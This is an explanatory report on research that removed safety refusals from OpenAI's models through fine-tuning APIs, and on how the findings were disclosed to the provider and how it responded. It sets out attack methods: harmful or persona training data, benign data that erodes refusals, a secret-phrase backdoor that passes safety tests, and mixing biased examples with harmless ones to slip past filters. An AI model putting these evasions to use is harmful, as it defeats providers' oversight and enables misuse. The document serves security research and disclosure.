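# Vendor notification and patching after research on fine-tuning API jailbreaks

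## How fine-tuning services work, where they can be screened, and what notifying a provider involves

A fine-tuning API is a paid service through which a company, the provider, further trains its closed language model on a customer's examples without handing over the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Businesses use these services to give a model a house style, a fixed output format or better command of a specialist field. Since 2023, researchers have also used them, mainly OpenAI's, to produce models that comply with harmful requests the original model refuses. Most of these researchers told the provider before they published. The provider's options for responding depend on how the service works, where it can screen for misuse, and disclosure customs that the software industry developed for a different kind of flaw.

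### From uploaded examples to a private model

OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes the procedure. The customer uploads a file of prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give. The file must contain at least ten examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with fifty good ones. The customer then chooses a base model and starts a job, which takes minutes or hours. When the job finishes, the customer receives an identifier for the new model and uses it in place of the standard model's name in later requests. The new model is private to the customer but stays on the provider's machines, so the customer can query it but not download it. OpenAI has since closed the platform to new users and is winding it down. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) also lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon among the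 companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced it.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to minimize −log π(y|x), averaged over the customer's examples, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. This formula has no term for safety. The model's habit of refusing harmful requests comes from an earlier stage, safety training, which also adjusted the weights, and the customer's job changes those same weights again. The provider's software makes the changes, so the customer doesn't need access to the weights. For this reason, Stanford HAI argued that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is much closer in risk to an open one than one would expect from the label "closed".

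An earlier explanation for why refusals fail before the model's other abilities do, given in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. This is enough to start a refusal, but little restrains the model if the answer starts another way.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 ordinary, harmless examples. The attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils) rose from near zero to as high as 85.7%. Comparison models trained on science questions lost only about 10% of their accuracy after the same fine-tuning. To explain the difference, the team measured how much the probability of a given answer changes when the weights shift slightly in the direction that affects it most. (This is the top eigenvalue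 of the Fisher matrix, the average of g·gᵀ, where g is the gradient of log π(y|x).) In one part of the final layer, this sensitivity grew 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for the science answers.

The fine-tuned model still had a signal for refusing, but a signal for complying was stronger. A few safety examples brought refusals back, and a fixed refusal-style prefix cut the attack success rate by 50% without further training. On this account, the harmful knowledge was in the model all along, and safety training had added a narrow route from that knowledge to a refusal, which almost any further training can disturb. Guo and colleagues also picked training examples that conflicted as little as possible with safety, and those did about as much damage as random ones. This suggests that screening out a few troublesome examples would not solve the problem. Such measurements require the model's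 weights, so outsiders can't easily check how well the explanation applies to commercial models.

One remedy would be to repeat safety training after every fine-tuning job. According to Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, providers do not usually consider this because repeating it for each request is costly and could undo the customisation the customer paid for.

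### Four points of intervention

Unlike a company that releases its weights, a provider can watch the whole process, which is a large advantage. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists four places to use it.

Data moderation comes first. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, scores the uploaded examples, and the provider rejects a dataset with too much flagged content. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes this as the focus of current safeguards. It takes little compute and stops a harmful job before training starts. But at this stage the provider has only the text, and the classifier usually judges one example at a time. A dataset can pass because the harm lies in the combination of examples or because the harmful part is encoded. In benign fine-tuning, where the data is ordinary and the user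 has no bad intent, there may be nothing for the classifier to find.

During training the provider controls the algorithm. It can mix safety examples into the customer's data, or add a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

L = L_CE(θ) + λ · D_KL(θ, θ₀)

Here L_CE is the ordinary training loss, θ₀ is the original weights and θ is the new ones. D_KL measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones, and λ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty applies to all customers, so the provider need not work out which ones are malicious, but it also constrains harmless training. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this penalty and several alternatives on smaller open models. They studied a related problem, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples,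 such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general. The penalty suppressed the misbehaviour well but interfered with learning an invented arithmetic task, presumably because that task required answers unlike the original model's. Mixing in randomly chosen ordinary examples left learning intact, but it gave less protection and made answers less coherent. The best results came from adding examples to which a misaligned model assigns a much lower probability than an aligned one does, though Kaczér and colleagues do not call any of the methods perfect.

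In a post-training evaluation, the provider tests the finished model with harmful prompts and withholds it if refusals have dropped too far. This is the first point at which anyone observes the model's behaviour, so it can catch accidental damage that data moderation cannot. But a test covers only the prompts in it, and some altered models answer harmful requests only when they arrive in a particular form. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured this effect in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, using an auditing agent, a language model with tools that inspects a fine-tuning job and scores its risk. When the agent could run only a standard benchmark of harmful prompts, it flagged 19.4% of harmful jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate ones. Checking performance on the customer's task is no substitute, because Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on that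 task barely changed as the share of harmful training examples rose.

The last screening point is inference, where filters check prompts and answers while the model is in use. These classifiers target the misuse itself, whatever was in the training data, and a provider can shut down a model that triggers them too often. However, they have to run on every request, and coded text hinders them as much as it hinders data moderation.

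Halawi and colleagues thought it would be fairly straightforward to combine the four imperfect checks into a defence against the attacks known before theirs, but that this would not be enough against a motivated attacker. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired attacks and defences from different phases of fine-tuning and found that a defence built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.

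Every check also needs a threshold, which determines how many harmful jobs it misses and how many honest ones it wrongly flags. When Egler and colleagues let the auditing agent read only the training data, it caught 18.1% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, 23.1% at a 1% false positive rate and 43.1% at 5%. These were hard cases, since every attack in the set already passed basic content moderation. The false positive rates are based on only 100 audits, twenty for each of five legitimate models, so 1% is a single audit. Suppose that one job in a thousand is malicious. At the 5% setting, a provider would wrongly flag about fifty honest jobs in that thousand and would probably miss the malicious one. One of the five honest datasets was in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, and a customer with a dataset like that might well be among the fifty.

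### Coordinated disclosure and the ninety days

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software customarily tell the vendor privately, allow time for a repair and then publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The US Food and Drug Administration requires medical-device companies to run coordinated disclosure programmes, according to *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024).

The best-known timetable belongs to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the vendor has 90 days to release a patch, and the team publishes the details 30 days after the release. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway, unless the vendor can deliver one within another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90. Google (2015) cited a 90-day policy at Yahoo and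 a 120-day one at ZDI, another body that discloses software flaws. Project Zero was still using its 90-day deadline in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed reports sent to Apple on 30 October with an expiry date of 28 January 2027. The one recent change, which Willis (2025) announced, is that the team now makes the existence of a report public within about a week.

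The deadline exists because letting vendors set the timing worked poorly. Google Project Zero (2019) describes more than a decade of that arrangement, for which the team reserves the term "coordinated". Many fixes took over six months and some never came. Vendors given deadlines had fixed 95.5% of reported flaws on time by July 2025. If a vendor declines to fix a flaw, the team publishes the details and its own assessment of the refusal.

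Google Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws on the grounds that a typical report covers only one link in a chain of exploits, which leaves an attacker with a lot of work to do, and that a patch usually arrives soon after a missed deadline. Both reasons seem weaker for fine-tuning services, because a paper may describe the whole attack and there may be no patch coming.

### Why a flaw in a model fits the custom badly

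Lohn and Hoffman (2022) anticipated much of this in *Securing AI*. A software vulnerability is usually a programming mistake in a particular place. Once someone corrects it, every user gets the same patch, and a version number shows who has installed it. A model's behaviour comes from data, so there is rarely a line of code to correct, and partial fixes reduce performance. They give the example of image classifiers, which can be fooled by subtle noise. The winning entry in a competition to fix that weakness cut accuracy from 79% to 62%, and the same kind of noise still fooled the classifier more than half the time. They also pointed out that customised models differ from user to user, so it is hard to verify who is safe. This problem is especially severe for a fine-tuning service, because every job creates a new model.

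Lohn and Hoffman's prediction that responsibility would shift from vendors to users fits less well here, because users cannot repair a closed model and some of them are the attackers. The provider does have one advantage over a software company, because it runs every copy of the model itself and can change a filter for all customers at once, without waiting for them to install an update.

A provider that receives a dataset with a report can easily filter out that dataset, and perhaps close variants of it, but the method still works if someone can write a different dataset that does the same job. Fixes can also lapse when the provider releases a new model. A fix built into the old model's weights does not carry over automatically, and fine-tuning can disturb the new model's own safety training. The attacks that Egler and colleagues assembled in 2025 included some published in 2023 and 2024,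 and they ran on OpenAI's models at the time.

Researchers and vendors disagree about how hard it is to fix jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards). Google has said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, disagree because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They may be right about jailbreaks by prompt, which are most of what they discuss, but it is unclear whether this also holds for training data that an attacker can rewrite in a new code.

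Researchers can also have trouble finding someone to tell. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. By August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could name only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. These were partly bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) with strict confidentiality terms. In their experience, it took personal contacts to get a finding to the right team. FLARE-AI, a shared reporting tool released in July 2026, is still at an early stage. It passes reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which has brokered software disclosures since 1988. Experts there will review the reports and arrange disclosure with the companies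 affected, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

### What can follow a report

Software disclosure naturally ends with a patch. For fine-tuning attacks, it helps to separate four outcomes by the result a retest would give. A retest is a later attempt to run the disclosed attack on the provider's current service.

| Outcome | What a retest finds | What remains |
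|---|---|---|
| The provider blocks the reported dataset | The original data fails; a new dataset built on the same idea works | The method |
| The provider blocks the method | The original data and fresh variants both fail | Other methods |
| The provider restricts access | Outsiders cannot run the test; approved customers may still succeed | The flaw, within reach of fewer people |
| Nothing visible changes | The original attack works as before | Everything, as far as an outsider can tell |

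Blocking a particular dataset is easy to confuse with blocking the method behind it. If a researcher uploads the old dataset and the provider rejects it, that shows only that the provider recognises that dataset. The researcher has to try variants to tell which was blocked. One variant that works shows that the method survives, but ten failures don't show that it has been blocked, because an untested variant might still work. Restricting access can protect the public quite well without repairing anything, provided the approved customers are honest and keep control of their accounts. The hardest outcome to interpret is no visible change. A provider may have added monitoring that lets the job finish and closes the account a week later, which at first looks the same from outside as ignoring the report.

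## GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023: the first widely noticed report to OpenAI

In August 2023 OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to fine-tuning. Its launch post, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, described one safeguard. To preserve the original model's safety features, OpenAI would screen all training data with its Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, and a second system built on GPT-4. On 5 October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that they had removed most of those features for less than twenty cents and, as far as they knew, without triggering any of OpenAI's safeguards.

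The team, from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research and Stanford, tested two models. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, where the only training setting they could change was the number of passes over the data. They also used their own machines to fine-tune Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model whose weights Meta had published.

Qi and colleagues tested safety with 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven uses prohibited in OpenAI's and Meta's policies, including malware, fraud and tailored financial advice. GPT-4 read each request and answer alongside the policy and scored the answer from 1 (harmless) to 5. Their main measure, the harmfulness rate, is the share of answers that scored 5. This is a strict version of the attack success rate, since it excludes even answers that scored 4. It also gives all eleven categories equal weight, and the team acknowledged that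 they did not measure how much damage an answer could do in practice.

### Three kinds of training data

The first experiment fine-tuned the models on openly harmful examples, which paired harmful requests with answers that fulfilled them. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, and a hundred raised it to 91.8%. The rate for Llama-2, an open model, rose less, from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and 80.0% with a hundred. None of the test requests appeared in the training data. In a Stanford HAI policy brief three months later, the same team took this to mean that fine-tuning had removed the guardrails from abilities the models already had.

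For the second experiment, the team wrote ten harmless examples that taught the model a new persona whose first priority was obedience. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to between 7.3% and 87.3%, depending on how long the training ran. The original model had scored 0% even with the same persona in its prompt. Qi and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had already built countermeasures against role-playing prompts. If so, those countermeasures did not prevent the model from learning the persona through fine-tuning.

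The third experiment involved no attack at all. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers that researchers use to make models more helpful. With Alpaca the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, or from 18 of the 330 requests to 105. With Dolly it rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2 also became less safe on both, reaching 16.1% and 12.1%, and on a dataset of questions about images it reached 18.8%. (The starting rates vary because each experiment used its own standing instructions, which the team kept the same before and after training.)

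The altered models remained good at ordinary work, and on some tasks they did slightly better than before.

### The disclosure and OpenAI's response

Qi and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI before publication. They did not say when, or describe a reply, but they mentioned "ongoing discussions to improve fine-tuning safety". OpenAI had launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo only in August, so it had at most a little over two months' notice of the results for that model, and probably much less. By comparison, Project Zero usually gives software vendors 90 days.

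The disclosure statement also warned that OpenAI might respond to the report by deploying mitigations that were not in place during the experiments, so anyone who repeated the work later might get different results. The team considered this risk to reproducibility "acceptable in exchange for the enhanced safety of model releases".

This concession makes later retests hard to interpret. If the attack fails when someone repeats the experiment on OpenAI's service, OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the repetition may differ from the original in some way that matters. To help with retesting, Qi and colleagues released their code and reported results on a public set of harmful prompts as well as their own. The Llama-2 half of the study does not depend on OpenAI, so anyone with the weights can still check it. The team at first withheld its 330 test requests because some altered models had answered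 with what looked like real links to malicious websites. By the time the paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024, the team was giving vetted researchers access to the requests.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a specific fix. The conference version repeats that mitigations "may be deployed" but names none. In January 2024, Stanford HAI still described every existing mitigation as fallible, including those available to a provider that controls the fine-tuning service.

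OpenAI gave the researchers credits to use its models for this study and, according to Princeton Engineering, later helped fund further work by Qi, Mittal and Henderson through its Superalignment Fast Grants. Its screening may also have improved. *Using Harmless Data to create Harmful AI*, a 2025 account of a later attack, describes a moderation system that stops training when it detects harmful data. The 2023 approach also did poorly in a 2025 test on the newer GPT-4o. Something had probably changed by then, but it is unclear what, when, or whether the researchers' report was the reason.

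There was no announcement, even though the New York Times' *Researchers Say Guardrails Built Around A.I. Systems Are Not So Sturdy* (2023) brought the study to a general audience two weeks after the paper appeared. A day before Qi and colleagues released their paper, another group had released one on "shadow alignment" with a very similar conclusion. *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs*, in the newsletter Interconnects, suggested that the shadow alignment paper may have drawn less notice because it didn't include results on OpenAI's service or a benchmark.

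### The mitigations the team considered

Better data moderation was the obvious fix, and there was plenty of room to improve it for openly harmful data. Qi and colleagues ran their hundred harmful examples through several filters. OpenAI's public Moderation API flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Perspective flagged 4% of the requests and 17% of the answers, and Detoxify flagged 6% and 27%. The fine-tuning service's own screening flagged none of the examples, and the team thought this might be because OpenAI had set it very conservatively. The GPT-4 judge from the safety tests gave all hundred the highest harmfulness score.

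OpenAI had already promised screening by GPT-4 in its launch post, so the capability existed, and the weakness presumably lay in the system's instructions or threshold, which ought to be fixable. However, catching a hundred harmful examples doesn't show how many legitimate datasets the same judge would reject. The ten persona examples passed every filter the team tried, including the GPT-4 judge. Moderating data also requires a provider to inspect its customers' files, which may contain private or commercially valuable material.

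Qi and colleagues also tried adding safety examples to the customer's data, pairing harmful requests with refusals. The table gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate in each case. The last column shows the lowest rate among the three amounts of safety data they tried.

| Training data | Original model | After fine-tuning | With safety examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 23.0% |
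| 10 persona examples | 0% | 87.3% | 13.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary data) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% |

Safety examples helped in all three cases but never restored the original level of safety. The team expected this shortfall because OpenAI had trained the original model with a more elaborate method based on human feedback. The examples helped least with ordinary data, where the rate fell by a little over a third, compared with three quarters or more for the two attacks. This may be partly because the ordinary dataset, Alpaca, is far larger, so the safety examples made up a much smaller share of the training data. But adding more safety examples did not obviously help, as the rate was 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000.

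An attacker can also fool a post-training evaluation. To show this, the team gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor by training it to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. On the ordinary test, its harmfulness rate was 4.2%, close enough to the original model's 1.8% that it might well pass. With the phrase added, the rate rose to 63.3%, still below the 91.8% produced by the same number of harmful examples without a backdoor.

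Other proposals would change the model before customers can fine-tune it. A provider could remove harmful material from the model's initial training data, though Qi and colleagues cautioned that a model can still generalise to harmful behaviour from mostly suitable data. The provider could also try to build a model that resists harmful retraining. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes an early attempt at such a "self-destructing" model, by a group that also included Henderson. In a restricted setting, the model worked well on its intended task, but retraining it for a harmful one had little advantage over starting from scratch. The researchers called the work extremely nascent, and a provider could hardly have offered it as a patch in 2023.

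### Why ordinary data is the hardest case to patch

A provider can usually respond to a reported attack by blocking the examples or closing the account that uploaded them, but neither response works for the Alpaca result. A moderation system that finds nothing harmful in Alpaca is working correctly, and the customer who uploaded it has done nothing wrong. OpenAI could have refused that dataset, but other collections of helpful answers can have a similar effect, as Dolly did, and many customers want to train on helpful answers.

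That leaves the provider to act during training or after it. Some of the damage depends on the training settings. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on Alpaca with a higher learning rate or smaller batches, safety generally fell further. A provider controls these settings on its own service and can avoid the riskier ones. But the 16.1% figure for Llama-2 came from the officially recommended settings, so careful settings only limit the problem.

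Testing a model after fine-tuning should work better with honest customers than with attackers, because an honest customer does not plant a backdoor. But OpenAI would still have had to decide how much loss of safety to accept. If it had required fine-tuned models to be as safe as the original, the Alpaca and Dolly models would both have failed, and the company would have withheld models from customers who had followed the rules. A looser standard would have let some less safe models through. Either standard is defensible, but neither would restore the safety lost in fine-tuning.

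Fine-tuning damaged safety unevenly across categories. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories in both models, which may reflect gaps in the safety training or the pretraining data. Qi and colleagues suggested that providers strengthen those categories in advance, which could reduce accidental damage for all customers without anyone having to inspect their data.

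They also foresaw that an attacker might look for harmless datasets that do unusual damage, and others have since shown that this is possible. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites 2024 work by He and colleagues, who selected existing benign examples whose internal representations in the model resembled those of harmful data, and found that training on them degraded safety. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings selected in a similar way raised the jailbreak rate of models that process sound from single digits to as much as 87.12%. We can't infer much about a typical customer from this worst case, but it means a malicious customer can look just like an honest one.

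Without a patch, the provider can still warn customers. Stanford HAI recommended telling them that fine-tuning may remove the original model's safeguards, and ideally giving them tools to restore those safeguards. Its example was a company that customises a model for a school app without realising that this also removes the safety measures. Qi and colleagues thought such a company should invest in safety as heavily as the original developer, which seems a lot to ask of a small business that chose a hosted service partly to avoid that work.

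It was also unclear who would be liable if the app harmed a pupil. Qi and colleagues thought that, even if existing law made someone liable, fine-tuning might break the causal link to the model's original developer. Interconnects argued that the link breaks when someone downloads Meta's model and runs it independently, but not when OpenAI both trains the customised model and serves its answers. The second view fits OpenAI's service better because, although customers supply the data, OpenAI runs the training that weakens the model and then hosts the customised version.

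## The GPT-4 fine-tuning preview: a filter that blocked one dataset and passed others

By November 2023 OpenAI was letting a small number of outsiders fine-tune GPT-4, then its most capable model. The GPT-3.5 Turbo results had left open whether a stronger model would hold on to its refusals better. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, found that it didn't. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of safety training that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer it towards better ones.)

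The team, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Stanford, was taking part in a red-teaming effort with OpenAI, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses. So OpenAI presumably knew about the project before the team had findings to disclose. As in the GPT-3.5 Turbo study, the researchers could set only the number of passes over the data.

Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that fulfilled it, written by a weaker open model without safeguards. This raised the attack success rate on 59 test requests from 6.8% (four requests) to 94.9% (56 requests). The four requests that the original GPT-4 fulfilled were mild ones for an article promoting gambling, some tax advice and two dubious marketing emails. The researchers thought it was ambiguous whether three of these four broke OpenAI's rules.

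These figures aren't directly comparable with the ones for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zhan's team also counted partly harmful answers, which complied but advised against the act, whereas Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the worst score. The test requests also came from the same pool as the training requests, which probably makes the attack look more effective than it is. In an April 2024 revision, Zhan and colleagues reported on 16 harder requests. The fine-tuned model answered ten of them directly. It refused the other six until the researchers had made it more agreeable over several turns of conversation. The same method did not work on the original model.

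Fine-tuning only slightly reduced the model's ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 69.0%. An attacker could therefore use a weak model to unlock a strong one and keep the strong one's knowledge. The team estimated the total cost at under $245, though it had to guess the price of GPT-4 fine-tuning because OpenAI did not yet sell that service.

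### OpenAI's first mitigations

Zhan and colleagues disclosed the result to OpenAI, which added what they call "a set of mitigations" before the paper came out. The team then ran the attack again, which amounts to a first retest by the people who found the flaw. Qi and colleagues could not report a similar retest for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Zhan and colleagues found that OpenAI now filtered "certain input prompts that are harmful", which made the attack harder. But they wrote that "our training examples still pass the safety mechanisms put in place".

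The two statements are hard to reconcile if they describe the same filter. All 340 training examples were built around harmful requests, so a filter that looked for such requests in uploaded files should have caught at least some of them. Perhaps it did, but flagged too few to reject the file. Or the new filter may have checked only requests to the finished model, leaving the training data with no new screening. The paper doesn't settle this, and it gives no success rate for the second run and no dates for the disclosure or the mitigations. Outsiders can tell that OpenAI changed something, but not at which of the four screening points.

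### What the filter caught by December, and what it missed

On 21 December 2023, about six weeks after Zhan's paper appeared, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, published their own tests of the preview in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*. They found a data moderation filter that worked quite well on openly harmful data. The filter rejected a set of ten harmful examples and another of a hundred. It also rejected two datasets that other researchers had used to train GPT-3.5 and an older model to reveal people's email addresses.

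OpenAI accepted both of FAR AI's harmful datasets for fine-tuning GPT-3.5. After the model was trained on the larger one, 91.9% of its answers received the worst possible score. OpenAI had apparently built a better filter for the GPT-4 preview but not applied it to the cheaper model that ordinary customers were using, even though Qi and colleagues had reported this weakness by October. Pelrine and colleagues don't date their GPT-3.5 jobs, however, so OpenAI may have extended the filter before their paper came out.

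For GPT-4, the team switched to fine-tuning data with nothing harmful in it. They tested each resulting model on 520 harmful requests, and an unmodified GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, as in the Qi study.

| Training data for GPT-4 | Filter | Mean harmfulness | Answers scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1.07 | 0.8% |
| Openly harmful answers | Rejected | – | – |
| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | Passed | 1.13 | 1.3% |
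| Passages from novels | Passed | 2.88 | 34.4% |
| 100 questions with safe answers | Passed | 4.36 | 71.2% |
| Two of the ordinary datasets combined | Passed | 4.6 | 80.8% |

Alpaca alone barely affected GPT-4. It had done considerable damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo in the earlier study, which is some evidence that GPT-4 was more resistant, although that study used far more of the dataset. But a hundred answers that human raters had labelled safe were enough to undo most of GPT-4's refusals. The questions in that set were often provocative, so the examples showed the model engaging with sensitive topics, and that may have mattered more than how harmless the answers were. Adam Gleave, FAR AI's founder and the supervisor of the work, offered a similar explanation in *Exploitable by Default*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said that safety training teaches a model both to help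 and to avoid harm, and that examples of helpful answers reinforce helping while the model forgets to avoid harm.

The fine-tuned models got these high scores on requests that had the opening words of a compliant answer attached. The original GPT-4 consistently refused even with those words attached, so the fine-tuning did make a difference. Without them, though, the worst model in the table gave top-scoring answers to only 3.5% of requests, and it might well have passed a post-training evaluation that used harmful questions alone. This is what one would expect if safety training mostly shapes the first few words of an answer.

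The lower score for novels is also less reassuring than it looks, because many of that model's remaining answers repeated the question or went off topic instead of refusing. The model had lost some of its helpfulness along with its safety.

Pelrine and colleagues' announcement, *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (2023), also describes three models trained for narrower kinds of harm. One produced hostile output about a chosen politician after training on as few as 15 biased examples. Another, trained on ten real email addresses, gave the correct address for at least ten of twenty AI researchers who were not in its training data. The third put a malicious link into its code in two out of three test queries. Three queries are too few to establish a rate, but the result shows that the filter let the training job through.

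According to Gleave, the filter would have flagged the political examples if the team had uploaded them alone, so the researchers mixed them with harmless ones. He also doubted that safety tests on the finished model would catch this kind of attack, unless they happened to include questions about that politician. Monitoring the model in use could catch it, but only after some harm. That may be tolerable for political bias, but not for instructions on building weapons, because the user still has the information after the account is closed.

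### Two accounts of one dataset

Pelrine and colleagues at FAR AI also tried the training data from Zhan and colleagues, who had written that it still passed moderation. The FAR AI team found it "flagged and blocked by OpenAI moderation" and concluded that "that vulnerability has been removed", but all their own fine-tuning attacks still worked.

Both statements date from 2023, though they look like a disagreement about 2024 because the current versions of the papers, Zhan's from April 2024 and Pelrine's from August, describe the filter as it was at the time of writing. Zhan's statement that the data passed appears word for word in the text from around 10 November 2023. The April revision only moved it under a new heading, so it isn't evidence of a new test. Pelrine's statement that the filter blocked the data was already in the version of 21 December 2023, about six weeks after Zhan's.

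The simplest explanation is that OpenAI tightened the filter in those six weeks. It had the team's report, and the press had since covered the story. On 4 December, the University of Illinois shared New Scientist's coverage under the headline *GPT-4 developer tool can be exploited for misuse with no easy fix* (2023). If so, both teams' findings were correct when they wrote them, and they differ because OpenAI changed the filter after the first report.

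Still, neither team describes seeing the filter change, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced a change. Zhan's group worked under a red-teaming arrangement, and its account may have had different checks from FAR AI's. Pelrine and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the dataset, whether they uploaded it unchanged, or how many examples triggered the filter. A file close to the filter's threshold could pass in one form and fail in another.

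The April revision includes an experiment that was not in the November text. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on random portions of their original 340 examples, but the paper doesn't say when. If they ran those jobs after December, parts of a supposedly blocked dataset were still getting through, but if they ran them earlier, perhaps before the first mitigations, the experiment has no bearing on whether the block worked. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, presented at a computational linguistics conference in June 2024, reports no new finding about the filter.

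The order of the two statements is clear, and the filter probably changed between them. Dated job records from either team, or from OpenAI, would most likely show whether it did.

### Whether FAR AI notified OpenAI

There is less information about vendor notification here than for Zhan's report. Neither the main text of FAR AI's technical report nor its public announcement mentions notifying OpenAI in advance or receiving a reply. The acknowledgements include thanks to OpenAI for credits to use its models, which shows some contact, but OpenAI could have provided the credits without knowing what the researchers would find.

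In the Cognitive Revolution interview, which took place after publication, Gleave said that if he found a flaw in a leading model in the future, he would "definitely tell the developer first" and allow four weeks to three months, depending on how long a mitigation would take. He didn't say whether FAR AI had done this with its GPT-4 findings. If it had, OpenAI knew of them by about 22 November at the latest, and every attack still worked a month later. Otherwise, OpenAI may have learned of them when everyone else did.

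He also doubted that a notice period could produce a fix. He thought that making fine-tuning safe would take substantial research progress, and that until then the best a provider could do was to "really lock down access" to the service. If no patch is possible, waiting to publish mainly keeps other researchers and customers from learning about the problem.

Gleave argued for publishing because the attacks were obvious enough for capable adversaries to find anyway, and because far more people could work on defences outside the AI companies than inside them. He also wanted policymakers to know about such failures, because a company that alone knew of them would have reason to play them down. He accepted that publication would probably lead to slightly more attacks by less sophisticated people. That risk seems worth taking for the models of 2023, which could do only fairly limited harm, but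 it gets harder to justify as models improve.

OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to FAR AI's fine-tuning findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the findings led the company to change the filter again.

### Blocking the data and blocking the method

Pelrine and colleagues wrote that the vulnerability had been removed, but their test showed only that OpenAI's filter rejected Zhan's file. Neither team reports uploading new examples made in the same way.

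The filter could have caught the original file in two ways. Most of Zhan's requests came from a public list of 520 harmful ones, so OpenAI could have matched them word for word. That would stop anyone who reused the list, but not someone who wrote new requests. Or OpenAI could have lowered the amount of harmful content it tolerated in any file. FAR AI's results somewhat support the second explanation, because the filter also rejected harmful datasets that had no connection to Zhan's team. So OpenAI may well have done more than block a single dataset, and may have closed the easiest route, which was to upload a file full of openly harmful examples.

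FAR AI still got most of the way to the attack's goal, a GPT-4 that complies with harmful requests, using data the filter had no reason to reject. The filter did make the result worse for an attacker. Zhan's model complied with 94.9% of unmodified requests, whereas FAR AI's best model trained on ordinary data needed prompting tricks to reach 80.8%. That difference would matter little to an attacker who can write a good prompt, though it might stop a careless one.

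Filtering is also less effective because the attack needs so few examples. In the April revision, Zhan and colleagues found that about thirty of their examples brought the share of harmful answers close to 100%, although more of those answers were only partly harmful. If a provider deletes flagged examples and trains on the rest, a filter that caught nine in ten of the original 340 would leave 34, about enough for the attack to work. Rejecting the whole file is much safer, but the provider then has to decide how many flags justify a rejection.

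A provider can't reject every file that contains a flagged example. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless example in a hundred, an honest customer with 5,000 examples would have about fifty flags, and the provider would turn away nearly all its large customers. It therefore has to tolerate some flags, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. Gleave did not know OpenAI's actual threshold, but he thought a more sophisticated filter would make an attack harder without ruling it out. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* that any defence that looks for individual harmful examples has fundamental limits.

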